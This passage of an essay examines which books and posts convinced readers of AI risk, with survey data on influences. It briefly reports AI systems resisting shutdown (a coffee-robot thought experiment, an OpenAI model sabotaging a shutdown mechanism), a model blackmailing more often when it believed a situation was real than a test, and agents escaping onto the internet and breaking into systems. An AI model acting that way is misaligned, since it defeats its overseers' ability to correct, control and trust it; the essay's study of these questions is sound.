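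Neel Nanda, who is known for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned, also mentions the novel. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, he says it "holds a very special place in my heart". He got into effective altruism through the novel and LessWrong when he was much younger, and later through a university society. He had competed for Britain in the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and intended to go into finance. Near the end of his degree, he was tired of work that seemed useless and decided that the risk from AI "seemed really important". He set aside a year for internships to find out whether he could contribute.

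Several years passed between the reading and the decision, and Nanda doesn't claim that one led straight to the other. He finds the basic argument "really compelling", which is that human-level AI could happen, would be a very big deal and wouldn't go well by default. But he says he only put together a coherent story of how it might happen later, while working in the field, and he calls that change of belief "secondary to the more emotional things". It mattered more that he enjoyed interpretability and was good at it. He also had "lots of friends who are also working on these problems", and that mattered too. He describes himself as risk-averse and inclined to conform, and being around clever people who shared the worry made it comfortable to act on. He also acknowledges that it is very hard to tell whether a belief is nonsense when all your friends hold it.

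Nanda supports his trust in these people with an example from outside AI. In January 2020, most people thought COVID wasn't a big deal, but some of the people he knew who worried most about extinction disagreed. The cyclist's essay similarly describes a housemate who spent a lot of time on rationality forums and filled a cupboard with soup while everyone else in the house rolled their eyes. Being right about the pandemic is some evidence of good judgement about neglected dangers. But it isn't evidence for claims about recalcitrance or the fragility of value, so a reader who came to believe in AI risk partly for this reason was relying to that extent on a track record.

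Public accounts may leave out *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In Astral Codex Ten's post on the novel, Alexander says, in a joking tone, that he still meets bright young MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them why in public, they mention their adviser, but later they admit in private that it was the fan fiction. He gives no numbers. But *Superintelligence* is by an Oxford professor, and it is easier to tell an employer that the book led to one's career than to credit fan fiction. If many people feel this way, embarrassment partly determines which texts they name in public.

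## Human Compatible, The Most Important Century and the works of 2025

Stuart Russell, who published *Human Compatible* in 2019, is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. Computer scientists who disliked what he wrote about AI couldn't treat him as an outsider, as they could Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who never went to university. Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series followed in 2021, the online scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. By 2025 many readers had used a chatbot, which makes it harder to separate a text's effect on them from the chatbot's.

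### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Russell thinks AI researchers have been defining success wrongly. As Rohin Shah explained in his *Alignment Newsletter*, they call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives, and they supply the objective themselves, such as winning a game or getting people to click on things. Russell calls this the standard model. Its weakness is that people are bad at writing down everything they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgetting that this would include his food and his daughter. A machine that is bad at pursuing an incomplete objective does little damage, but a very capable one will find harmful ways of achieving it that nobody thought to forbid.

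Russell's present-day example is social media. He says that algorithms that maximise clicks make their users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. The evidence for this is weak. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander cites a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others in which YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers. The example still explains how a fixed objective could go wrong, but Alexander suspects that it persuades people mainly because the press had already told them that AI was doing this kind of harm.

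People can't rely on an off switch either. A robot whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His example applies Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence to an everyday task.

Russell wants researchers to build machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. If someone told such a machine to make paper clips, it would treat the order as evidence of what the person wanted. It would probably guess that the person wanted a metal rod bent into clips. If it thought there was even a small chance that the person wanted the whole world turned into clips, it would ask before doing anything drastic.

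### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, explains why uncertainty might make a robot accept being turned off. In the paper's model, the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know how good the action would be for her.

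Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses Russell's example of a robot assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely.

- If Rob books at once, the expected value is the midpoint of the range, 10.
- If he does nothing, it is 0.
- If he asks, there is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth something positive to Alice, on average 30, and she says yes. There is a 40% chance that it is worth less than nothing, and she says no. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

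Asking is better by 8, the expected harm it avoids (a 40% chance of a bad booking multiplied by an average loss of 20). Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that asking is always best if the action could turn out either good or bad and the human always judges correctly. Rob has no reason to resist being switched off, because Alice will only do it when he would have made things worse for her.

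The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. Suppose he thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and +90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, by mistake or because she is fooling herself, a few errors are enough to cancel the half-point gain.

| Rob's estimate of the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Rob stops asking if she errs more than |
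|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% of the time |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of the time |

So the more certain a machine is that it understands people, the fewer mistakes they can make before it overrides them. Sometimes it should override them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone. The worry is that a much more capable machine might treat adults the same way.

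Yudkowsky objects that once the machine has learned all it can from watching people, it will no longer be uncertain about what they want and will have no reason to defer to them. Shah replies that a machine which had learned correctly would know that people don't like to be killed, so its refusal to defer would do little harm. The danger is a machine that has learned the wrong thing and is sure of it. But Ryan Carey, another critic, notes that an off switch is a last resort, so it shouldn't depend on the machine's beliefs being right. Russell answers that the machine should never completely rule out any possibility about what people want. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take too much computing power.

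Neth has a more basic doubt about whether the proof applies to today's language models. It assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs perfectly, and nothing in the design of these models obviously makes them work like that.

All these objections are to Russell's solution. A reader who accepts his diagnosis but rejects his solution can finish the book more worried than he is, and may also expect the problem sooner. Russell thought human-level AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in understanding language. Shah suspected in 2019 that learning alone might be enough, and language models have since improved largely because companies trained bigger networks on more data.

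### Why Russell's name mattered to technical readers

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander values *Human Compatible* partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled this role, but it was five years older and by a philosopher. Alexander also found it openly weird, while he could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along. Russell's argument needs only the premise that AI will become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this could go badly. It doesn't depend on an explosive takeoff. More people can accept that argument, but accepting it needn't make them think catastrophe much more likely.

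Technical readers have good reason to care who is speaking. Specialists have heard outsiders make confused claims about AI for decades and have learned to discount them. If Russell had misunderstood how AI works, his colleagues would have noticed, and he had little to gain by criticising the approach he teaches in his own textbook. An insider's worry is therefore better evidence than an outsider's, though someone who knows how to build AI may not know whether it could take over the world. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who also reviewed the book, credits Russell with more of the relevant prestige than any earlier writer on the subject. But the reviewer had skimmed the textbook and suspected that it taught what was popular among academics, while the interesting results came from elsewhere.

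Russell also answers objections that specialists had heard from one another. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still have power over them. For readers who had relied on these objections, Russell's replies may have mattered more than anything he says about objectives.

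Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, gives the plainest testimony. In an endorsement quoted in Alex Turner's *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Pearl says *Human Compatible* "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. He then adds, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." He cites Russell's standing but no step of the argument. Publishers collect such endorsements to sell books, and this one is too short to show what Pearl believed before. Still, endorsers don't usually call themselves converts. Bengio, who also won the award, called the book essential reading but still thought for the next few years that AI research was on a good path.

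Other technical readers describe smaller effects. Turner had already spent two summers at Russell's research centre, and mostly valued the book as a way to reach other people. He had doubts about Russell's programme, which seemed to him to need one component after another to be nearly right. Lovelace (2021), a data scientist, writes in *Human compatible book review* that he has seen the benefits of digital technology but is open to the possibility that his work has unintended consequences, and hopes AI researchers are equally open. He thinks following Russell's suggestions would make catastrophe less likely, but that some risk would remain even if researchers followed them exactly.

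### Why Karnofsky thinks this century matters so much

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence, and then Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. He sums up his argument in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. The argument starts with economic growth rather than AI.

For as long as anyone alive can remember, the world economy has grown by a few percent a year. Karnofsky says this can't last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms. At 2% a year, the economy would by then be about 10^86 times as big as today's. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than ten thousand trillion economies the size of today's. Ten thousand years is short compared with the history of our species, so the present rate of growth is brief and unusual.

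The calculation mainly undermines the assumption that, because steady growth is normal, the next century will be like the last. It doesn't show that anything dramatic will happen soon, since growth could fade gradually over several thousand years.

Karnofsky then gives a reason to expect growth to speed up. For most of history, more food meant more people, who had more ideas about how to produce food. In his example, eight people have one idea each, and each idea makes the food supply 1.5 times as large. Eight units of food then become about 205, enough to feed 205 people with 205 ideas. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago because people who became richer no longer had more children. AI could restore it if companies could turn money directly into more researchers by running more copies of a system that does research, which Karnofsky calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and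 Technological Advancement). In standard models of economic growth, full automation of innovation would send productivity to infinity this century.

As with Bostrom's takeoff, the real economy would reach limits first, and much depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Experiments, factories and clinical trials also take time, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Someone who thinks these delays matter most can accept everything Karnofsky says about past growth and still expect a fairly ordinary century.

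The forecasts in the series date from 2021, when Karnofsky wrote that no AI model had yet been even 1% as big as a human brain, measured by the computations it performed. Researchers at Open Philanthropy had estimated when developers could afford to train much bigger models. From their estimates and a survey of AI researchers, he concluded that something like PASTA would more likely than not be developed this century. He warned that AI forecasting was not yet a proper field and had no expert consensus like the one on climate change.

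"More likely than not by 2100" now looks very cautious. By 2025 AI agents could do programming tasks that take people hours. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. A reader today needs much less persuading that AI might take over all of science, though it hasn't done so. Karnofsky says comparatively little about why such systems would have the wrong goals. He warns that things could "very quickly go sideways" if they did, but most of the argument for that has to come from elsewhere.

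### Who convinced Karnofsky, and whom he convinced

Karnofsky doesn't credit a book with changing his own mind. He makes "few-to-no claims to originality" and says that most of the series came from years of discussion, especially with effective altruists and rationalists, and from research by Open Philanthropy's staff. He names Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, as immediate sources of much of his thinking, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky as general influences. But he says it is hard to trace particular ideas to particular people. If he finds this hard despite the care he took over his acknowledgements, a reader who credits a single text may be simplifying.

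The belief also came before *The Most Important Century*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said the hypothesis was already shaping how his colleagues used a great deal of money and talent. He wanted people to have something to read about it.

Few readers seem to say in public that the series changed their minds. The closest example is a moderator's note on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's roadmap to the series, in which Ruby writes that it "may be the most compelling extant write-up" of the case that we live in an exceptionally important time. Ruby doesn't mention what they believed before reading it. Many of the people who read the series on LessWrong must have known the main ideas already, so it was less likely to change their minds. Karnofsky also asked readers who were convinced not to rush to "do something", which is good advice, but readers who follow it are less likely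 to have dramatic stories to tell. The series may still have influenced people who award grants or choose careers and never write about what they read.

### AI 2027 and the reader who changed careers

*AI 2027* narrows Karnofsky's century to a dated scenario that follows a fictional American company through the next few years. It has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people slow AI development in time. Its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement, even though he stood to lose about $2 million.

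The founder of the AI lab Lossfunk explains the scenario's main mechanism in Inverted Passion's *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*. A computer can check whether a program works, so companies can train AI to program with very little human help, and it should improve quickly. Once it programs better than any human, a company can use it to develop the next AI, which will be better still. If nobody has solved alignment by then, each new system may have goals its makers didn't intend and be more capable of acting on them. The founder was "frankly shocked" that the scenario predicted this within two or three years.

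Bostrom had made few firm claims about timing, so *AI 2027* filled a gap. Readers can also check its story against events as time passes. But the probabilities of a scenario's stages multiply, like those of the steps in the outline, so a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, even if the detail makes it feel more believable. Still, some people dismiss AI risk because they can't imagine how it would happen, and one plausible route is enough to answer them, even if events turn out differently.

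In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike writes that he thought of extinction by AI as science fiction until he read *AI 2027* in May 2025 and found it scary. He "got curious" and spent the next six months reading books on AI safety, taking a course and studying research papers, and decided that he needed to move his career into the field. He tells this story at the start of a piece meant to persuade sceptics.

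Mike says *AI 2027* made him look into AI risk, but he credits his later reading for what he found. His reasons fit this account. He hasn't adopted the scenario's dates, and expects that people could build a dangerous enough technology in the next 5 to 25 years. He explains the danger with Bostrom's paper clips and Russell's thought experiment about aliens who announce that they will arrive in 5 to 20 years. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it thought the situation was real and 6% when it thought it was a test. But the first evidence he offers is the opinion of eminent people, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Without *AI 2027* he might not have started reading that May, but AI was constantly in the news that year, so something else might well have prompted him a few months later.

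The American vice-president, JD Vance, also said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He evidently took the question seriously, but he didn't say the text had changed his view.

### The argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

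Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book for people who had never read the Sequences and never would. It reaches its conclusion in far fewer pages than *Superintelligence* and puts it in the title. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes the full version, which applies to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". The argument goes roughly like this:

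1. Companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. A process called gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system performs better, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in new situations.
2. A system that is good at achieving things will behave as if it wants things, and this process doesn't let developers choose what those are. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans ended up wanting sex and then invented contraception.
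3. A superintelligence would therefore have strange goals of its own, with no need for people and with better uses for their resources.
4. It would win any conflict, and humanity would not get a second try.
5. So everyone must stop until people know much more than they do now.

The second point is about how a machine could want anything, a question that puzzles many newcomers. The Lossfunk founder gives the example of a thermostat, which tends to bring a room back to a set temperature. Whether we call that a want makes no practical difference. A system should worry people if it tends towards some outcome and is very good at overcoming obstacles.

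The argument that an AI with strange goals would kill everyone depends on a premise from the Sequences, that even a small error in an AI's values could be fatal. Someone who agrees with Thorstad about the AI that cares too much about green tea will reject that premise. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who has argued with Yudkowsky for years counts three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length and two equally important ones that they leave implicit. The reviewer agrees with about half of what they say and thinks their book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states".

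The reviewer also suggests that most people are less scared than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe that anyone can or will build superintelligence. The "if" in the title lets such readers accept the whole argument and stay calm. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, make a similar case without the "if". This essay also comes from Yudkowsky's institute, and he and Soares are among its authors. It says near the start that AI more capable than any human might arrive within a year or two, and that its authors would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It then argues that AI won't stop at human level, citing Go, where AI systems went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

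### Readers of the book in 2025 and 2026

Guyer returns most often to the point about growing AI. His main example, which isn't from the book, starts with a 2023 television report that a Google system had taught itself Bengali. He asks what would stop such a system from learning to build a nuclear weapon. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out soon after the broadcast that the system's training data had included Bengali. Guyer may be right that developers can't predict what their systems will do, but a false example helped convince him of it.

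The founder of Lossfunk read the book to find out whether running an AI lab was helping humanity or harming it. By the founder's account, the book turned uncertainty about whether AI could be an existential risk into a belief that the probability is "definitely non-zero". This is a modest change, since anyone who is uncertain about a danger already gives it some probability. According to the review, the founder also used to think that very intelligent beings would choose rational goals, but now accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. This change in a specific belief is better evidence of persuasion by argument than a change in a probability would be.

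The founder also rejected parts of the book, including its call for an immediate ban on AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a takeover to come without warning, but the founder thinks increasingly capable systems will give some warning first. The founder is least sure whether training will produce the drives for survival and resources that the argument depends on. Existing experiments also helped convince the founder. One in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down "made me sit up".

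In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, gives an unusually candid account of why he deliberately avoided the subject. He wondered how he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and did not make a big effort to prevent it. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian. Gowers stayed away partly because he thought he might be convinced, which is the reverse of a prior leaning towards the argument. People who keep avoiding a text for this reason never review it.

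Several things led him to read it. Tsimerman asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and he decided he ought to think harder about the risk. He began a blog post, but the subject became so topical that he had to start again. He also read more about an incident that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems, and he found parts of it disturbing. Then a mathematician sitting next to him at a conference dinner gave him a copy, and he "devoured it within 24 hours". He found it better than he had expected, and "useful for organizing my thoughts".

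The book organised Gowers's thoughts, which is less than changing his mind. A friend's example and the news had already made him take the subject more seriously. But the book did change what he wrote, because he had planned to discuss a different paper and ended up mostly responding to Yudkowsky and Soares. It also addressed his main objection. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he had argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now describes what he said then as the sort of argument that makes well-informed people roll their eyes. He adds that he finds it hard to separate what he has read from what he has worked out for himself.

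*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also reached people far from computing. In a review for *Family Medicine*, Huntington (2026) treats the danger from AI as relevant to family doctors and their patients, like climate change and nuclear war.

Well-known people have praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but praising a book is different from saying that it convinced you. On the book's website, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, calls it "clearly written and compelling", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wants everyone who cares about the future to read it and debate its ideas. Neither says that it changed his mind. In another endorsement, on the site's page *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, the former national security official R.P. Eddy calls the book a warning and adds, "I'll keep betting on humanity". A year after publication,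 Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio among those who had praised it. These people agree on so little else that a shared political leaning probably doesn't explain their praise, though a shared distrust of large technology companies might.

Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in a hearing in January 2026. His office also cites it in support of a bill on AI threats, saying that its title summarises the risk and that Soares was consulted on the bill. The book didn't convert Sherman, but it helped him make a case he had been making for nearly twenty years. He had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007.

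### Which premise each text supplies

| Text | What it mainly argues | What the reader has to get elsewhere | Who names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Machines with fixed objectives will pursue the wrong ones | When such machines will arrive, and whether they could win | Computer scientists and data scientists, such as Pearl and Lovelace |
| *The Most Important Century* | AI could automate science this century, with enormous consequences | Why such AI would have the wrong goals | Few people; Ruby praises it |
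| *AI 2027* | This could happen within a few years, by a route one can picture | Reasons to think each stage likely | Mike, who was new to the subject, and Vance |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | Confidence that someone will build it, and when | Guyer, the Lossfunk founder, Gowers, and many public figures |

These numbers are small, and the readers who wrote about the texts may not be typical. But readers often seem to value a text for giving them something they lacked. Pearl wanted to hear about the danger from an authority on AI, Mike hadn't been able to take it seriously, and the Lossfunk founder wanted a plausible path to extinction.

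The order in which someone reads the texts also affects how much each one seems to raise their estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence in the next few decades, and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. The total risk is 5%. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would raise the second figure to 60%, and *AI 2027* would raise the first to 80%, so a reader of both ends at 48%. If they read the book first, it adds 25 percentage points to the total and the scenario adds 18. If they read the scenario first, it adds only 3 and the book adds 40. The two texts persuade the reader of the same things in either order, but a reader who starts with the scenario will probably say that the book convinced them.

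## How much influence people assign to texts in surveys

The readers quoted so far either chose to write about a text or answered an interviewer who wanted a story. In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, surveyed 217 people. Most of them did longtermist work or were interested in it, and Open Philanthropy asked what had helped them get there. (Longtermists give great weight to how the distant future goes, and many work on AI risk.) The respondents gave texts a substantial share of the credit, but more to organisations and people they had talked to.

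These results are dated. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose thinks that most of the influences people described happened between 2015 and 2018, when *Superintelligence* was fairly new and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

### Who took part

Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, ran the survey to help Open Philanthropy decide what to fund. They asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had mostly come to their attention since the middle of 2017. They told the advisers to imagine that magic was about to bar the person from the field for ever, and to recommend the person only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it.

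Rose and Zabel invited 242 people, and about nine in ten answered. That is a very high rate for a form that probably took about three hours, though Open Philanthropy offered each person $200 for themselves or a charity. The few who declined can't have changed the results much, and the choice of whom to invite matters far more.

In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 39% of respondents had or were working towards a doctorate, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. They were much more involved in effective altruism than the people who answer the movement's general survey. Some did technical work on AI, and others worked on AI policy, biosecurity or the growth of effective altruism. Many were young and hadn't settled on a field.

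Advisers could only recommend people they knew about. Someone who became worried after reading Bostrom but never met anyone in the field had almost no chance of being invited. People who had joined organisations and made contacts were much more likely to be invited, so the survey probably overstates how much organisations and personal contacts mattered, compared with texts, to worried readers in general.

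### Four ways of scoring influence

Rose and Zabel did not ask what had convinced people. They asked what had increased each person's "expected positive impact on the world", compared with what people of similar ability and background usually achieve. They measured this in four ways:

- Before showing any list, they asked respondents to write down what had mattered since they were about eleven, then pick the four most important factors. Rose counted how often each factor appeared among the 867 picks.
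- Rose also counted how many people mentioned each factor anywhere in these free answers, however small its effect.
- They then showed respondents 34 organisations, works and places for discussion, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them.
- Finally, they asked respondents to name the three items on that list that had helped most.

Rose converted the ratings of the 34 items into points. "Slightly helped" was worth 1, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the equivalent ratings for hindering were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could choose more than one answer for an item, and Rose averaged them. Someone who said that the Sequences had both slightly hindered and helped them would therefore add (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point, the same as someone who said only that the Sequences had slightly helped. As a result, the total doesn't distinguish a mixed effect from a mild benefit.

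Rose's choice of 10 points for "helped a lot" is also a judgement. A book that three people said "helped a lot" gets 30 points, the same as a book that ten people said "helped". If "helped a lot" were worth 6, the first book would get 18. Respondents could give the top rating to at most three items, so an enthusiastic person couldn't give it to everything.

Rose calculated most results twice, once counting everyone equally and once giving more weight to people whose careers the advisers thought more valuable. A grant-maker has reason to weight people this way, but the equal count is more useful for studying how people come to believe in AI risk, because a valuable career doesn't make someone a better judge of what influenced them. The shares for texts, organisations and people are much the same in both calculations.

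### What the respondents credited

| Type of influence | Share among the 34 listed items | Share once specific people are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Works, such as books and blog posts | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and places for discussion | 10–20% | about 10% |
| Specific people | not included | about 30% |

Works have a smaller share in the last column mostly because specific people account for 30% of it, which leaves less for everything else. Without them, works would have 15 out of the remaining 65, or 23%, which is within the earlier range. The last column also comes from only one of the four measures, people's picks of their four most important factors.

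Those picks also show how small the share for texts can look when people may name anything. Only about 38% of the 867 picks were specific people or items on the list of 34. If works made up 15% of that 38%, they account for about 50 picks, or 6% of the total. Probably fewer than a quarter of the respondents put one of the listed texts among the four most important influences on their lives. The other picks ranged from "EA community" to "inherent altruism" and "my mom". Because respondents were comparing texts with every other kind of influence on their lives, a low share doesn't mean that the texts had little effect on their beliefs about AI.

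Rose nevertheless lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer among the influences that scored highly across several measures, and judges that their writing mattered as much to respondents as some whole organisations did. LessWrong was in a second group that scored well on some measures and worse on others. Rose and Zabel had asked people to count the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing separately from the forum.

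The highest-scoring items in the survey got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, the researchers had thought that a few efforts might be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. If one book had convinced most of the respondents, it should have received a much larger share of the points.

Influences associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, tended to draw more complaints than others. Some still had high overall scores, because a text can annoy many readers and matter greatly to others. Published conversion accounts are more likely to come from readers to whom the text mattered greatly.

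### When a friend recommends the book

Rose also read people's descriptions of how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, including rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. A personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36%. But a contact and a text often both play a part, because the contact recommends the text.

When sorting people by their main route, Rose therefore used a narrower rule, crediting a friend only if the friend contributed a lot to the experience. If a friend casually mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and the person loved it and ended up spending hours on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. A friend who merely recommended the Sequences didn't count as the main route either. Under this rule, personal contacts fell to about 26%. So for roughly 20 people, whether a person or something else brought them in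 depends on how Rose chose to count.

Rose reasoned that almost anyone could have recommended the novel, but no other book could have taken its place. The answers give this some support, since no single person had introduced more than two respondents. But for someone with only one friend who read such things, that friend may have been harder to replace than the novel. Someone with several friends on LessWrong might have come across Yudkowsky's ideas within a few months anyway.

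A text can influence people a great deal without being what first got them interested. About 4% of respondents first encountered effective altruism, rationality or existential risk in a class at school or university, and Bostrom's work introduced even fewer. Yet his work was among the most consistently influential on the list, so most of the people who credited him had presumably heard about these ideas somewhere else first. The London cyclist similarly listened to *Superintelligence* a year after a conversation with a DeepMind researcher.

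### Wait But Why

Rose and Zabel left one notable route off their list, the blog *Wait But Why*. Only a few respondents called it important, but it was the closest the free-text answers came to a surprise. Respondents named it as an introduction to these ideas about half as often as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

Two of the blog's posts brought people in. One was about choosing a career and linked to 80,000 Hours. The other explained superintelligence and drew on the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Readers persuaded by the second post may have accepted much of Bostrom's argument without opening his book, and would truthfully credit the blog. Scores for *Superintelligence* leave these readers out, so the scores probably understate how widely the book's argument spread, even if they accurately reflect how many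 people the book itself influenced.

### Why this isn't a measure of belief in AI risk

A job can increase someone's impact without changing their beliefs about AI. OpenAI, for example, did much better when Rose gave extra weight to the most valuable careers, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased their impact. The survey took place before a group of these employees left to found Anthropic, so it doesn't record what they thought of OpenAI afterwards.

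Singer's high score has a similar explanation. He is best known for arguing that people should do much more for the global poor and for animals. This can make a reader want to do as much good as possible, and years later the reader may decide, for separate reasons, that this means working on AI. Singer would then have influenced the reader's career without having convinced them of AI risk. Conversely, a book that convinced someone that AI is dangerous but didn't lead them to do anything about it would score nothing.

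Some reading is also counted under organisations. When a respondent wrote "Finding 80K online", Rose counted it towards 80,000 Hours, an organisation. 80,000 Hours publishes long articles on its website, and someone who found it online probably read some of them. So the 60–70% for organisations includes an unknown amount of persuasion by text.

These answers cannot show how persuasive any text is, because the survey consists almost entirely of people who were persuaded. Someone who finished *Superintelligence*, rejected its argument and went into an unrelated career would not have been on the advisers' lists. If one book persuaded 10% of its 1,000 readers and another persuaded 0.1% of its 100,000 readers, each would produce 100 believers, and a survey of believers would make the two look equally persuasive. A test that assigned people to read them would show that the first was a hundred times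 as persuasive.

The respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy could see who had written what, and many worked in fields it funded, so it had some reason to expect flattery. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the measures that used the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when people wrote freely. Flattery may not explain the whole gap. Respondents may have given Open Philanthropy credit for funding other things on the list, and the list may have reminded them of help they had forgotten. Rose suggests mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's score.

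But the same problem went beyond Open Philanthropy. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation, work or forum among their most important influences in their free answers, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. Rose suspects that when people are asked whether something helped them, they sometimes answer whether they like it instead. Graham and Coppock found something similar with questions about attitude change. If Rose is right, this would favour popular authors as much as popular organisations.

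### Whether texts or people lead now

The results of later surveys differ depending on whom they reach. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covered effective altruists in general and was open to anyone. About ten times as many people took it as took Open Philanthropy's survey. Of its respondents, 16.3% had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours. Podcasts had also become important, accounting for 15.2% of those who got involved in 2020.

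Personal contacts rose to 22.6% in the *EA Survey 2022*, compared with 13.5% for 80,000 Hours and 13.1% for books, articles and blog posts together. In the 2024 round, personal contacts fell to 17.9%, only 2.1 percentage points ahead of 80,000 Hours at 15.8%, while books, articles and blog posts had 12.7%.

Even that lead depends on how the survey divides up reading. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has its own category, with 8.4% in 2024. Adding it to the other books, articles and blog posts gives 21.1%, more than personal contacts, even without LessWrong and the articles on 80,000 Hours. But Alexander's readers were easy to reach because many of them came to the survey through his blog. Without those respondents, the blog's share falls to 4.6%, and writing and personal contacts are roughly level.

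In a 2024 survey, people highly engaged in effective altruism were about twice as likely as the less engaged to say that personal contact had been important in getting them involved (61% against 27%). The same was true of a book (36% against 18%).

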